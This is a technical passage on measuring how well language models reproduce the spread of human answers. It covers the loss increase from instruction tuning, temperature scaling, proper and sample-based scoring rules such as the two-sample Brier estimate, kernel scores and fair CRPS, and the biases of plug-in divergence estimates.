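A *pretrained* model, also called a base model, has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. An *instruction-tuned* model has had further training to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. In October 2025, Sorensen and colleagues compared the two kinds on Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Some tasks involve responses that vary from person to person, such as survey answers and film ratings. Others involve either interchangeable texts, such as poems in a set form, or draws from a known random process.

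Each task begins with a description and some example outputs, often from the same person, and the score is the model's loss on the next output. The researchers tested both versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats for each instruction-tuned model and kept the best, so a poor result is unlikely to be due to an unsuitable format.

On free-text tasks, the instruction-tuned version had a higher loss than the pretrained version in 117 of 144 comparisons, tied in 25 and had a lower loss in 2. On the opinions of UK residents, instruction tuning raised the loss from 164 to 203 nats for Gemma, from 168 to 210 for Qwen and from 167 to 176 for Llama. Most of Gemma's 39 extra nats must come from wording and detail. Broad views alone could explain them only if the instruction-tuned model gave people's actual views a typical probability of about one in 10¹⁷. A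 mixture of 1% pretrained Gemma and 99% noise would have a loss of at most 169, well below the instruction-tuned version's 203, yet people would much rather use the instruction-tuned version. The free-text results are good evidence that instruction tuning made these models worse at predicting how people write, but weak evidence about which opinions the models express.

Multiple-choice tasks avoid the problem of wording. For the World Values Survey, each model predicted a person's next answer from up to 21 earlier ones. *Calibration error* in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after its predictions are sorted into ten groups by confidence.

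| Model | Version | Loss (nats) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Pretrained | 1.50 | 42.1% | 0.015 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 4.10 | 40.4% | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | Pretrained | 1.74 | 41.1% | 0.020 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 4.35 | 40.6% | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretrained | 1.57 | 41.6% | 0.012 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 1.76 | 39.4% | 0.024 |

A uniform guess among ten options would lose only 2.30 nats, so the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen did very badly. Instruction tuning hurt Llama much less, which suggests that the amount of damage depends on how the developer tunes the model.

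### How much of the gap is overconfidence?

Qwen's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point while its loss more than doubled. This would happen if the model still ranked the answers almost as well as before but now gave far too much probability to its first choice. If that is the whole problem, raising the temperature should fix it.

On the A/B/C question, a model that reports (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) has an expected loss of 1.38 nats, compared with the minimum of 0.80. Raising the temperature to 3 changes the report to about (0.70, 0.18, 0.12) and lowers the loss to 0.81. But if the model swaps the probabilities of A and B, no temperature can correct their order. The lowest loss is then 1.10, at an infinite temperature, which gives each answer a probability of one third.

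Jo's experiments suggest that real models have both problems. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance between a small instruction-tuned Llama model's probabilities and the public's answers to questions from US opinion polls. The average distance was 0.22. The best single temperature reduced it by about a quarter, to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature separately for each question halved it, to 0.11. Temperature scaling can't reduce the average further, and even 0.11 isn't a practical result, because finding those temperatures requires the answers. The proportions could be different for log loss, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily, and for the larger models in Spectrum Suite.

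In free text, a higher temperature also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested seven temperatures on 12 models asked to sample from described distributions. At a temperature of 1.5, the Llama 3.2 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B already gave fewer valid outputs. No temperature matched further training at combining valid outputs with a good fit to the distributions.

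Sorensen and colleagues also found that training models on part of Spectrum Suite with the ordinary log loss improved their predictions on held-out data sources. Starting from pretrained weights, this training reduced Gemma's loss on the World Values Survey from 1.50 to 1.36 nats. Instruction-tuned models began with an average multiple-choice loss 2.62 times that of the models trained from pretrained weights, and the same training reduced this to 1.08 times. Most of the damage was therefore reversible, though this doesn't show how much of it a change of temperature alone would have reversed.

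Theory gives a reason to doubt that temperature could reverse all of it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) describe the ideal result of a standard training method that rewards preferred responses and penalises departures from the pretrained model. The method multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets the strength of the training. If two responses start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 with β = 30 makes one about 20 times as likely as the other. Raising the temperature shrinks this difference in probability, but it also flattens the differences that the pretrained model learned from human text.

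Dierking and colleagues trained models, including one from the Gemma 4 family, to favour one side in disagreements over cultural values. As training went on, the models got worse at giving the other side's answer when asked. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side, so excessive confidence wasn't the only problem. However, the training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial training mixes many objectives.

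### Results on newer models

The largest test so far is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It uses Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Nearly every instruction-tuned, reasoning or vision model had a higher log loss on these responses than the base model it came from. The gap also grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. These effects are consistent but small by the usual conventions.

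Binz and colleagues found that the later models' most probable answers agreed with people's less often than earlier models' did. If the later models were merely too deterministic, these answers should agree at least as often, so that can't be the only reason they predict people worse. Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, had a lower loss on new tasks, so further training doesn't have to make models worse at predicting people.

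*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's perplexity on human replies with its perplexity on its own replies, using free-text conversations from five sources, including Reddit. A model that matched the human distribution would have the same expected loss on both. The two perplexities were nearly equal for base models, but instruction-tuned models had low perplexity on their own replies and much higher perplexity on human ones. Each comparison uses a single model, so differences between tokenisers don't affect it.

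This test is good at detecting overconfident models, but a model that spreads its probability too widely can pass it without matching the target. On the A/B/C question, a model that answers in even thirds has a loss of 1.10 on both its own answers and people's.

### Training with other proper scores

Developers could train models with a proper score other than the log score, but the Brier and spherical scores of a whole text depend on the probabilities of all other possible texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by scoring each token separately and adding up the results, so each token's score depends on only 32,000 probabilities. The sum is still strictly proper, because a model that gives the right probability to every next token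 also gives the right probability to every text.

Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with each score. Models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The spherical and Brier scores did better in a second stage of training. In instruction tuning of LLaMA-7B, replacing the log score with the Brier score raised the average result on four translation tasks from 17.6 to 20.9 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Fine-tuning a smaller translation model with the Brier or spherical score also raised BLEU, but made the model's log score markedly worse. Shao and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use several scores and not rely on perplexity alone.

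These gains aren't evidence of a better match to a distribution, because the translation tests searched for a highly probable output and so measured the quality of that output, regardless of the probabilities given to other answers. An example in the same work suggests why those probabilities might become less accurate. Suppose one answer has a share of 90.1% and 99 others have 0.1% each. A model that always gives the first answer has an infinite log loss, but its Brier score is only 0.01 worse than a perfect model's, and its spherical score only 0.0001 worse. Training with either the Brier or the spherical score therefore does little to preserve rare answers.

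Work on alternatives has since moved to models that predict lists of numbers instead of tokens. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to one such design. Shao and colleagues used another, in which each list stands for several tokens. They could not compute likelihood or perplexity for this model, and they trained and evaluated it with proper scores that need only samples.

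## Can a model be scored properly from its samples alone?

An evaluator who can't see a model's probabilities can usually still draw answers from it. Frongillo and colleagues call a score *black-box proper* if it uses only independent samples from the model and the target, and its expected value is best when the two distributions are equal. Such scores exist, but the most obvious candidate isn't black-box proper.

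### Why observed shares reward concentration

That candidate is to count the model's answers and treat the observed shares as its probabilities. Suppose an evaluator knows the target q, draws n answers from the model and finds that answer x has a share of p̂(x). The squared distance Σ (p̂(x) − q(x))² looks like a reasonable loss. The observed share equals p(x) on average, but it varies from sample to sample with a variance of p(x)(1 − p(x))/n. The expected loss is therefore

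Σ (p(x) − q(x))² + (1 − Σ p(x)²) / n

The second term here is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and it grows as the model's answers spread out. It therefore depends on the model, unlike the similar term that appears when annotators stand in for the target.

Take a yes/no question to which 10% of people answer yes, and let p and q stand for the two shares of yes. The expected loss is 2(p − q)² + 2p(1 − p)/n. Setting its slope to zero gives the model's best share:

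p = (2nq − 1) / (2(n − 1))

When people answer yes 10% of the time, a model scored on five samples does best by never answering yes. Its expected loss is then 0.020, compared with 0.036 if it matches people exactly. The best share of yes answers rises to 5.6% with ten samples and 9.6% with 100. On the A/B/C question, where the human shares are 70/20/10, a model scored on two samples does best by always answering A.

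### Counting matching pairs

The evaluator can remove this bias by estimating the extra term from the same answers and subtracting it. For each answer, p̂(x)(1 − p̂(x))/(n − 1) has exactly the right expected value. If the evaluator has only a sample of human answers in place of q, the corrected loss is

(share of model–model pairs that match) − 2 × (share of model–human pairs that match) + (share of human–human pairs that match)

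where no answer is paired with itself. Two independent model answers match with probability Σ p(x)², a model answer and a human answer with probability Σ p(x)q(x), and two human answers with probability Σ q(x)². The expected total is Σ (p(x) − q(x))², which is zero only when p = q.

Two answers from the model and two from people are enough to score the model properly, however long the list of possible answers. Frongillo and colleagues call this "somewhat remarkable". The score is correct only on average, though, and a score from four answers is very noisy. The corrected loss can also be negative, because a perfect model averages zero and its better-than-average samples must fall below that. For example, if ten model answers and ten human answers both split 7/2/1, the loss is −0.10.

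The human–human term doesn't depend on the model, so an evaluator who only wants to compare models can drop it. One human answer y is then enough, together with two model answers x₁ and x₂:

loss = 1[x₁ = x₂] − 1[x₁ = y] − 1[x₂ = y]

The loss compares two answers sampled from the model with one person's answer. It is −1 if at least one model answer matches the person's, +1 if the two model answers match each other but not the person's, and 0 if all three differ. For a given human answer y, the expected loss is Σ p(x)² − 2p(y), which is the Brier score minus 1.

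| Model on the A/B/C question | Chance of −1 | Chance of 0 | Chance of +1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human shares | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.54 |
| Always A | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Even thirds | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.33 |

The first two models differ by 0.14 on average. The evaluator needs about 120 human answers before this gap is twice its standard error, even when scoring both models against the same people. Drawing more model answers per person and averaging over all the pairs reduces the noise.

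### Only polynomials have unbiased estimates

Frongillo and colleagues prove that a divergence can be estimated without bias from n model answers and m human answers exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most n in the model's probabilities and at most m in the target's. The degree in each is the largest number of those probabilities multiplied together in any term. Squared distance needs two answers from each side, the Brier score needs two from the model and one from a person, and Σ (p(x) − q(x))⁴ needs four from each. Total variation distance contains absolute values, so no fixed number of answers gives an unbiased estimate of it.

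A score can be estimated without bias from n sampled answers if and only if it is a polynomial of degree n or less in the model's probabilities. The chance of drawing a particular sequence of n answers is a product of n of those probabilities. The expected value of a score computed from the samples is the sum of its values for each sequence, weighted by these chances, so it must be such a polynomial. Conversely, every such polynomial can be estimated without bias, because any product of up to n probabilities can be. For example, the share of ordered triples of samples that are A, A, B estimates p(A)²p(B).

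A strictly proper score needs more than one model answer, however many human answers the evaluator has. With only one, the expected loss is an average of the losses for each possible answer, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the model can minimise it by always giving the answer with the lowest loss. Any benchmark that draws one answer per prompt and averages a grade has this limitation, whatever the grade measures.

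*Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that two common scores for diffusion language models, which turn random noise into text, can rate a model that produces only one text above real writing. The scores are perplexity, which measures how predictable each text is to another language model, and within-text entropy, which measures how varied its words are. Both grade texts one at a time. When the researchers replaced 512 real texts with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage, perplexity improved from 15.1 to 6.4 and entropy improved from 5.44 to 5.74 nats. They also prove that, for texts of equal length, some mixture of at most three texts from a collection has exactly the same two scores as the whole collection.

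### The log score needs a random number of samples

No score computed from a fixed number of model answers has the cross-entropy as its expected value, because the expected value of such a score is a polynomial in the model's probabilities and the cross-entropy is logarithmic. When the list of possible answers is finite, the score's expected value also has an upper limit, but the cross-entropy grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that people give approaches zero.

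Frongillo and colleagues get round this by making the number of answers random. They write the log score as an infinite series:

−ln p(y) = (1 − p(y)) + (1 − p(y))²/2 + (1 − p(y))³/3 + …

The kth power is the chance that k model answers in a row all differ from y. Estimating it takes at least k answers, so the whole series needs samples of every size. The evaluator therefore draws the sample size from a Poisson distribution, which can produce any whole number. If the average size is α and T of the answers differ from y, then T(T − 1)…(T − k + 1)/αᵏ is an unbiased estimate of the kth power. This estimate is zero when k is larger than T, so the sum ends and the loss is finite for every sample.

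Frongillo and colleagues leave the variance of their scores to later work. For this score, the variance is infinite unless the model always answers y, so a few huge values would dominate any average. This happens because the last term of the sum is (T − 1)!/(αᵀ), and its square grows faster with T than the probability of such a large sample shrinks.

A stopping rule works better. The evaluator draws answers from the model until one matches the person's. If the first match comes on draw N, the score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), or 0 if N = 1. The fraction 1/k enters the sum only if the first k answers all miss, which happens with probability (1 − p(y))ᵏ, so the average score is again −ln p(y). The standard deviation never exceeds 1.3 nats. But the method takes 1/p(y) draws on average, and it never finishes if the model can't produce the person's answer.

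### BrierLM

Matching pairs and waiting for a match are both impractical for long texts. Pretrained Gemma's loss of 164 nats on UK residents' opinions corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁷¹ for a typical text. Two texts from the model will practically never match each other or a person's text, so the two-sample Brier estimate will practically always be 0, whether the model is good or bad. The score is still strictly proper, but no feasible number of samples would distinguish good models from bad ones.

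*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao et al.), whose model provides no likelihoods, avoids this problem by comparing only short pieces of text. At each position in a human-written text, the evaluator gives the model the preceding text and draws two continuations. The two-sample Brier estimate is then applied to the next one, two, three and four tokens, treating each sequence as a single answer. *BrierLM* is the geometric mean of the four averages, multiplied by 100 and with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The four estimates are unbiased, but their geometric mean is slightly biased, and this bias shrinks as the amount of text grows.

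Shao and colleagues checked BrierLM on ordinary language models, for which they could also compute cross-entropy. Across models and stages of training, the two scores had a correlation of −0.966, and their rankings had a correlation of −0.991. This is good evidence that BrierLM can be used to track a model's progress in training without access to its probabilities. But nearly any sensible score improves during training, so the result is weaker evidence that the two scores would agree about models with different kinds of error, such as a pretrained model and its overconfident instruction-tuned version.

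BrierLM also shares a weakness of likelihood. The evaluator supplies human text before each prediction, so the mixture of 1% good model and 99% noise would again score almost as well as the good model.

### Similarity in place of exact matches

To score whole texts, an evaluator can give partial credit for answers that are similar but not identical. A *kernel* k is a function that gives a similarity for any two answers. If X and X′ are independent samples from the model and y is a human answer, the *kernel score* is

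S(p, y) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, y)

where E stands for the expected value. The loss is the average similarity among the model's own answers minus twice their similarity to the human answer. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, point out that if k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is the Brier score minus 1.

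Suppose two model replies both compare time to a river in slightly different words, with a similarity of 0.9, while a person compares it to a thief, with a similarity of 0.2 to each reply. The estimated loss is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the second reply had compared time to a thief, in different words from the person's, the loss would have been 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.9. The exact-match version gives 0 in both cases.

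Adding the average similarity between two human answers to the average kernel score gives the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is zero when the distributions are equal. Gruber (2024) notes in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* that MMD isn't strictly a proper scoring rule, because it needs several human answers. If a prompt has only one human answer, an evaluator can compute the kernel score but not MMD. Both rank models in the same order on average, since they differ by a term that depends only on the human answers.

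The *energy score* uses distances instead of similarities. Written as a loss, it is

2 E‖X − y‖^α − E‖X − X′‖^α

A model gets a good energy score if its answers are close to the human answer and far from each other. According to *Prequential posteriors* (2025), the score is strictly proper for any exponent α between 0 and 2, provided the distances have finite averages. It is not strictly proper at α = 2, because the formula reduces to twice the squared distance between the human answer and the average of the model's answers. A model that always gave the average human answer would then do as well as one that matched the whole distribution.

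### When is a kernel score strictly proper?

The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that kernel scores are proper for any *positive definite* kernel. With such a kernel, each answer can be described by a list of features, possibly infinite, so that the similarity of two answers is the dot product of their lists. The expected loss is then the squared distance between the model's average list and people's average list, minus a constant, so it is lowest when the two averages are equal.

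The score is strictly proper only if no two different distributions have the same average list. Kernels with this property are called *characteristic*. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Probability Measures* (2020) gives the Gaussian kernel as an example for points in ordinary space. This kernel assigns two points a similarity of 1 if they are identical, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

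Cosine similarity, a common choice for comparing texts, is not characteristic. Its features are just the embedding scaled to a fixed length, so two distributions with the same average scaled embedding get the same score. In two dimensions, a model whose answers have embeddings pointing north half the time and south the other half gets the same score as one whose embeddings are split evenly between east and west, because both average to zero.

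Even with a Gaussian kernel, the guarantee applies to embeddings, not to the texts behind them. If "I support the tax" and "I oppose the tax" had the same embedding, the score would be the same however a model divided its answers between them, so it would be proper but not strictly proper. In practice the two embeddings would probably be close but not identical. Suppose people and the model both choose between two fixed texts with a similarity of k, and p and q are the shares of each that choose the first text. The squared MMD is then 2(1 − k)(p − q)². At a similarity of 0.98, any error in the shares counts for a fiftieth of what it would with exact matching. Small differences in style could easily outweigh a large error in opinion, even though the score is strictly proper.

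*Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a method for checking whether a company is really serving the model it advertises. Exact matching can detect any difference between two models given enough samples, but may detect very little with few. A kernel based on how many characters or tokens differ at the same position was more effective, although it cannot detect some differences however many samples it has. An evaluator who wants a score that works on a few hundred texts therefore has to decide in advance which differences matter and choose a kernel that is sensitive to them.

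### Comparing collections of texts

Jiang, Chen and colleagues propose such a score for long texts, called Kernel Text Discrepancy. They run each text through GPT-2-large, an older language model, and record how its internal states are distributed over the tokens, and its state at the last token. They then compare the generated and real texts with a Gaussian kernel, leaving out pairs of a text with itself. They fix every setting using a separate set of real texts, because a kernel chosen after seeing the results could favour one of the models being scored.

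*Open CDLM* warns that an encoder that cuts off long texts misses any change after the cut. It also shows that kernel scores respond weakly to rare errors. If a share ε of a model's output comes from some bad distribution and the rest is perfect, its squared MMD is ε² times that of a model that produces only the bad output. An otherwise perfect model that writes nonsense 1% of the time therefore has one ten-thousandth the squared MMD of a model that writes only nonsense. The paper's remedy is to count important rare events separately.

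A discrepancy also needs a baseline. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) computed the squared MMD between model-written and human-written text, and between samples of human text. The human-to-human distances were much smaller than any model's distance from human text, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. Rewording the prompt changed the distances but not the ranking of the models, and adding human examples to the prompt helped only slightly. The distances don't show what the models got wrong, because each one combines every feature the kernel is sensitive to.

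Energy distance, which compares two samples as MMD does but with distances, can even improve while likelihood gets worse. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained two models on pairs of human-written replies from Reddit and StackExchange to favour the reply that readers preferred. They measured the loss on unseen human replies and the energy distance between embeddings of the models' replies and human ones. When the models had first been fitted to human replies, preference training made both measures worse in all four combinations of model and website. When they started from ordinary instruction-tuned models instead, the loss again rose in all four, but the energy distance fell in three.

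Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the training pairs carried information about both how people write and what readers like. A model that didn't yet write like people could learn from the information about how people write. Its replies could therefore become more human on the whole while its probabilities for the exact words of other human replies fell. Someone who wants to generate realistic replies should probably give more weight to the energy distance, as long as the embedding captures what matters to them.

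### Separating bias from variance

Training the same kind of model several times gives a slightly different distribution each time. Gruber and Buettner show that the expected kernel score over such runs is the sum of three parts. The *noise* depends only on how varied the human answers are, the *bias* is the squared distance between the average of the models' distributions and the target, and the *variance* measures how much the models' distributions differ between runs.

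Suppose people split evenly on a yes/no question. If half of the training runs produce a model that always answers yes and half produce one that always answers no, the average is correct and the whole error is variance. If every run produces a model that answers yes 80% of the time, the whole error is bias. Combining the models would remove the error in the first case but not in the second. Samples alone are enough to estimate the variance, and Gruber and Buettner recommend using at least ten models with at least ten samples from each.

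They used this to study how image generators lose minority groups. They trained 20 models on different sets of handwritten digits in which only about 1% of the images were zeros. After about five passes through the data, the models became worse at drawing zeros. The added error was all bias, while the variance kept falling. Consistent results from repeated training are therefore no evidence that a model has kept minority answers, since every run may lose the same ones. The experiment used small image models, so it does not establish whether language models lose minority opinions in the same way.

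The average similarity among a model's own outputs, which is one term of the kernel score, can be computed without human answers. Gruber and Buettner found that it predicted the error well in their experiments, but the direction varied. Models with more varied output had larger errors for images and smaller errors for speech.

### Fair scores for weather ensembles

Weather forecasters have the most experience with scores of this kind. A forecasting centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives an *ensemble* of N forecasts, and later makes one observation. For a single quantity such as temperature, the usual score is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), a version of the ranked probability score for numbers on a continuous scale. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, writes it as

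E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

which is half the energy score in one dimension with an exponent of 1.

The plain estimate averages the second term over all N² pairs, including the N pairs of a forecast with itself. Those pairs have a distance of zero, so the ensemble gets only (N − 1)/N of the credit due for its spread, which is half with two forecasts and 98% with 50. As Roberts notes, this rewards overconfidence, as squared distance does when an evaluator plugs in observed shares. The *fair* CRPS leaves out the self-pairs and divides by N(N − 1). It estimates the score of an infinitely large ensemble, so forecasters can use it to compare ensembles of different sizes, as *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) does.

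The log score is harder to correct. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a fair version, but it holds only when the forecasts follow a normal distribution. In that work, the uncorrected log score favours ensembles that are too spread out, which is the opposite of the CRPS's bias, so an evaluator can't assume that small samples always reward the same kind of error.

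Fair scores depend on the forecasts being independent. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, kept the plain CRPS because its ensemble reused a limited set of starting conditions. Roberts studied methods that adjust each forecast using information from the others. Tuning these methods on the fair CRPS improved the score by spreading the ensembles too widely, which made the forecasts less reliable. A method that adjusted each forecast separately avoided this problem, whether it was trained on ensembles of three forecasts or nine.

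The fair CRPS has a related weakness even when no one adjusts the forecasts. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) points out that if all the forecasts but one equal the observation, the last can take any value without changing the score. The paper therefore defines an "almost fair" score that mixes in some of the plain CRPS.

The two-sample Brier estimate behaves the same way, because one matching answer gives a loss of −1 whatever the other answer is. This does no harm on average when the two answers are independent. But if an evaluator asks for both answers in one reply, a model can always write A and then B. On the A/B/C question, one of them matches the person's answer 90% of the time, so the average loss is −0.90. A model that matches the human shares exactly in separate calls has a worse average loss, −0.54.

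## How far can a divergence estimated from samples be trusted?

In most published comparisons between models and people, the evaluator counts the answers on each side, treats the observed shares as true probabilities and computes a distance between them. The result is a *plug-in estimate* rather than a score designed for samples. It depends on the choice of distance, the number of answers and, in free text, which replies the evaluator counts as the same answer.

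### What each distance penalises

Besides total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, evaluators often use two other measures. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The average m includes every answer that either side gives, so neither term can be infinite. The divergence lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum 1, and some report the square root of the divergence.

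The *Wasserstein distance* requires a distance between each pair of answers. It is the smallest possible total, over all the moves of probability that turn p into q, of the amount moved times the distance moved. For answers in a row, one step apart, it equals Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, where P(k) and Q(k) are the total probabilities of the first k answers under p and q. The ranked probability score uses the squares of these differences.

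In the table, the target is again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the answers ordered A, B, C. Each model has a tenth of its probability in the wrong place.

| Model | Probability moved | Total variation | KL(q‖p) | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | A to B | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | A to C | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | C to B | 0.10 | infinite | 0.040 | 0.10 |
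| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | C to A | 0.10 | infinite | 0.036 | 0.20 |

Total variation distance is the same for all four models. KL divergence is infinite for the two that never answer C, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is several times higher for them than for the other two. Wasserstein distance depends only on how far the probability moved, so it adds no penalty for losing a minority answer.

Survey questions often have options that are mostly ordered, plus one such as "Refused" that has no place in the order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used three measures on OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew's surveys: the Wasserstein distance, which treats the options as ordered; the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order and keeps "Refused" as an answer; and the average of the two. Weighting the two distances equally doesn't give them equal influence,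 because the one that varies more from model to model will mostly determine the ranking.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners in security operations centres. The models were close to the practitioners by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The *chi-square divergence*, Σ (p(x) − q(x))²/q(x), ranked the models very differently and showed large mismatches for most of them. It divides each squared error by the target share q(x), so the same error counts 50 times as much when the target share is 1% as when it is 50%.

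Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models gave too much probability to rare options. But with only 20 people, there is a 54% chance that none of them will choose an option that 3% of practitioners favour. A model that correctly gave that option 3% would then appear to overestimate it.

Distances also depend on the question. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that the Wasserstein distance between GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and people's was larger on questions where people disagreed more. Any model that nearly always gives the most popular answer will show this pattern, because its total variation distance is roughly the share of people who chose another answer. An average distance over contentious questions therefore can't be compared with one over questions where most people agree.

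### One respondent as the target

All these measures are zero when p = q and positive otherwise, but this guarantees a fair ranking only if the evaluator knows q. Suppose the evaluator has one random person's answer to the A/B/C question and treats it as a target distribution that gives that answer a 100% share. The total variation distance is then 1 minus the probability the model gave to that answer, which is the improper linear score written as a loss. It averages 0.30 for a model that always says A and 0.46 for one that matches the human shares, so the less accurate model ranks higher.

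| Expected distance from one respondent | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein | KL, respondent to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.30 | 0.208 | 0.40 | infinite |
| Human shares | 0.46 | 0.219 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Three of the four measures score the model that always outputs A as better. KL divergence ranks the two models correctly because, with a single respondent, it is the log score, which is proper.

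Adding a few respondents doesn't solve the problem. With three, the model with the human shares beats the always-A model, with a total variation distance of 0.28 against 0.30. But a model that answers A two thirds of the time, B one third and C never beats both, at 0.25. With five respondents, the best possible report is (0.8, 0.2, 0). Absolute error is lowest at the median of what the evaluator might observe, not the mean, and the median share for C is zero because most groups of five include nobody who answers C. With the three to five judgements per item that Kohli found typical, a developer who tunes a model to minimise its total variation distance therefore trains it to drop minority answers.

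### Why identical distributions look different

Now suppose the evaluator samples answers from both the model and people. On a yes/no question that splits 50/50, a model that matches people perfectly might say yes 53 times in 100 while people say it 46 times. The estimated distance would then be 0.07, although the true distance is zero. Chance can make either share larger, but the distance is positive in both cases, so the errors don't cancel out. With n answers on each side, the average estimated distance is about 0.564/√n, which is 0.056 for 100 answers. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

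This upward bias is largest for the best models. With 100 answers on each side, the average distance is 0.056 for a perfect model and 0.070 for one whose share of yes answers is off by 5 percentage points. For a model that is off by 30 points, the average is almost exactly 0.30, because chance rarely reverses a gap that large. Sampling noise therefore makes it harder to tell good models apart, but bad models are still easy to recognise.

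The bias also grows with the number of possible answers. If S answers are equally common, the average distance between two samples of n from the same distribution is about

0.564 × √((S − 1)/n)

provided that each answer turns up several times. With 100 answers on each side, it is 0.11 for five options and 0.17 for ten. A benchmark that mixes questions with two and ten options will therefore make a perfect model look three times worse on the longer ones.

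For free text, the estimated divergence is almost always 1, even when the two distributions are identical, because the samples rarely have a text in common. If a million texts were equally likely, two samples of 100 would have about a 1% chance of sharing one.

KL divergence has a further problem when a model's sample misses an answer that the model does give. If a model has the human shares on the A/B/C question, a sample of ten answers will include no C 35% of the time, and the estimated divergence will then be infinite. Evaluators avoid this by *smoothing*, which adds a small number to every count but also moves both distributions towards equal shares, hiding part of any real difference.

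### How many answers are enough

Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance*, worked out how the estimation error grows with the number of possible answers, S. (The L₁ distance is twice the total variation distance.) In the worst case, the plug-in estimate from n samples has an error proportional to √(S/n), so n must be much larger than S. The best possible estimators do about as well with n samples as the plug-in estimate does with n ln n, so they need many more than S/ln S samples, a modest saving.

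These estimators handle nearly equal shares separately, because noise causes the most error there, where the absolute value |p(x) − q(x)| has a sharp corner. Jiao and colleagues use the observed shares as usual away from the corner. Near it, they replace the absolute value with a polynomial, which can be estimated from samples without bias. They also prove that, even when the target is known, no method can reach the best possible rate if it estimates the model's shares without using the target and then plugs them into the distance.

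For continuous outcomes, no estimator of total variation distance can guarantee an expected error below one half, however large the sample. Always guessing 0.5 without looking at any data gives the same guarantee. This limit follows from a result about the lowest error rate a classifier could achieve in telling two distributions apart. Any useful estimate for long texts must therefore rest on assumptions about which texts are similar.

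Detecting that two distributions differ takes fewer samples than measuring by how much. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) proves that distinguishing equal distributions from ones at least ε apart in L₁ distance takes a number of samples proportional to the larger of S^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and S^(1/2)/ε², where S is the number of possible answers. With a million possible answers and a large difference, S^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with about 72,000 for S/ln S and a million for the plug-in estimate. These figures omit constant factors, so they are useful for comparing the three tasks but not for deciding how many answers to collect.

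### Separating a model's error from noise

The simplest precaution is to sample the same number of answers from every model. Suppose two models both match a 50/50 human split, and the evaluator compares each with the same 1,000 people. The measured distance from the human answers will average 0.058 for a model sampled 50 times and 0.022 for one sampled 500 times.

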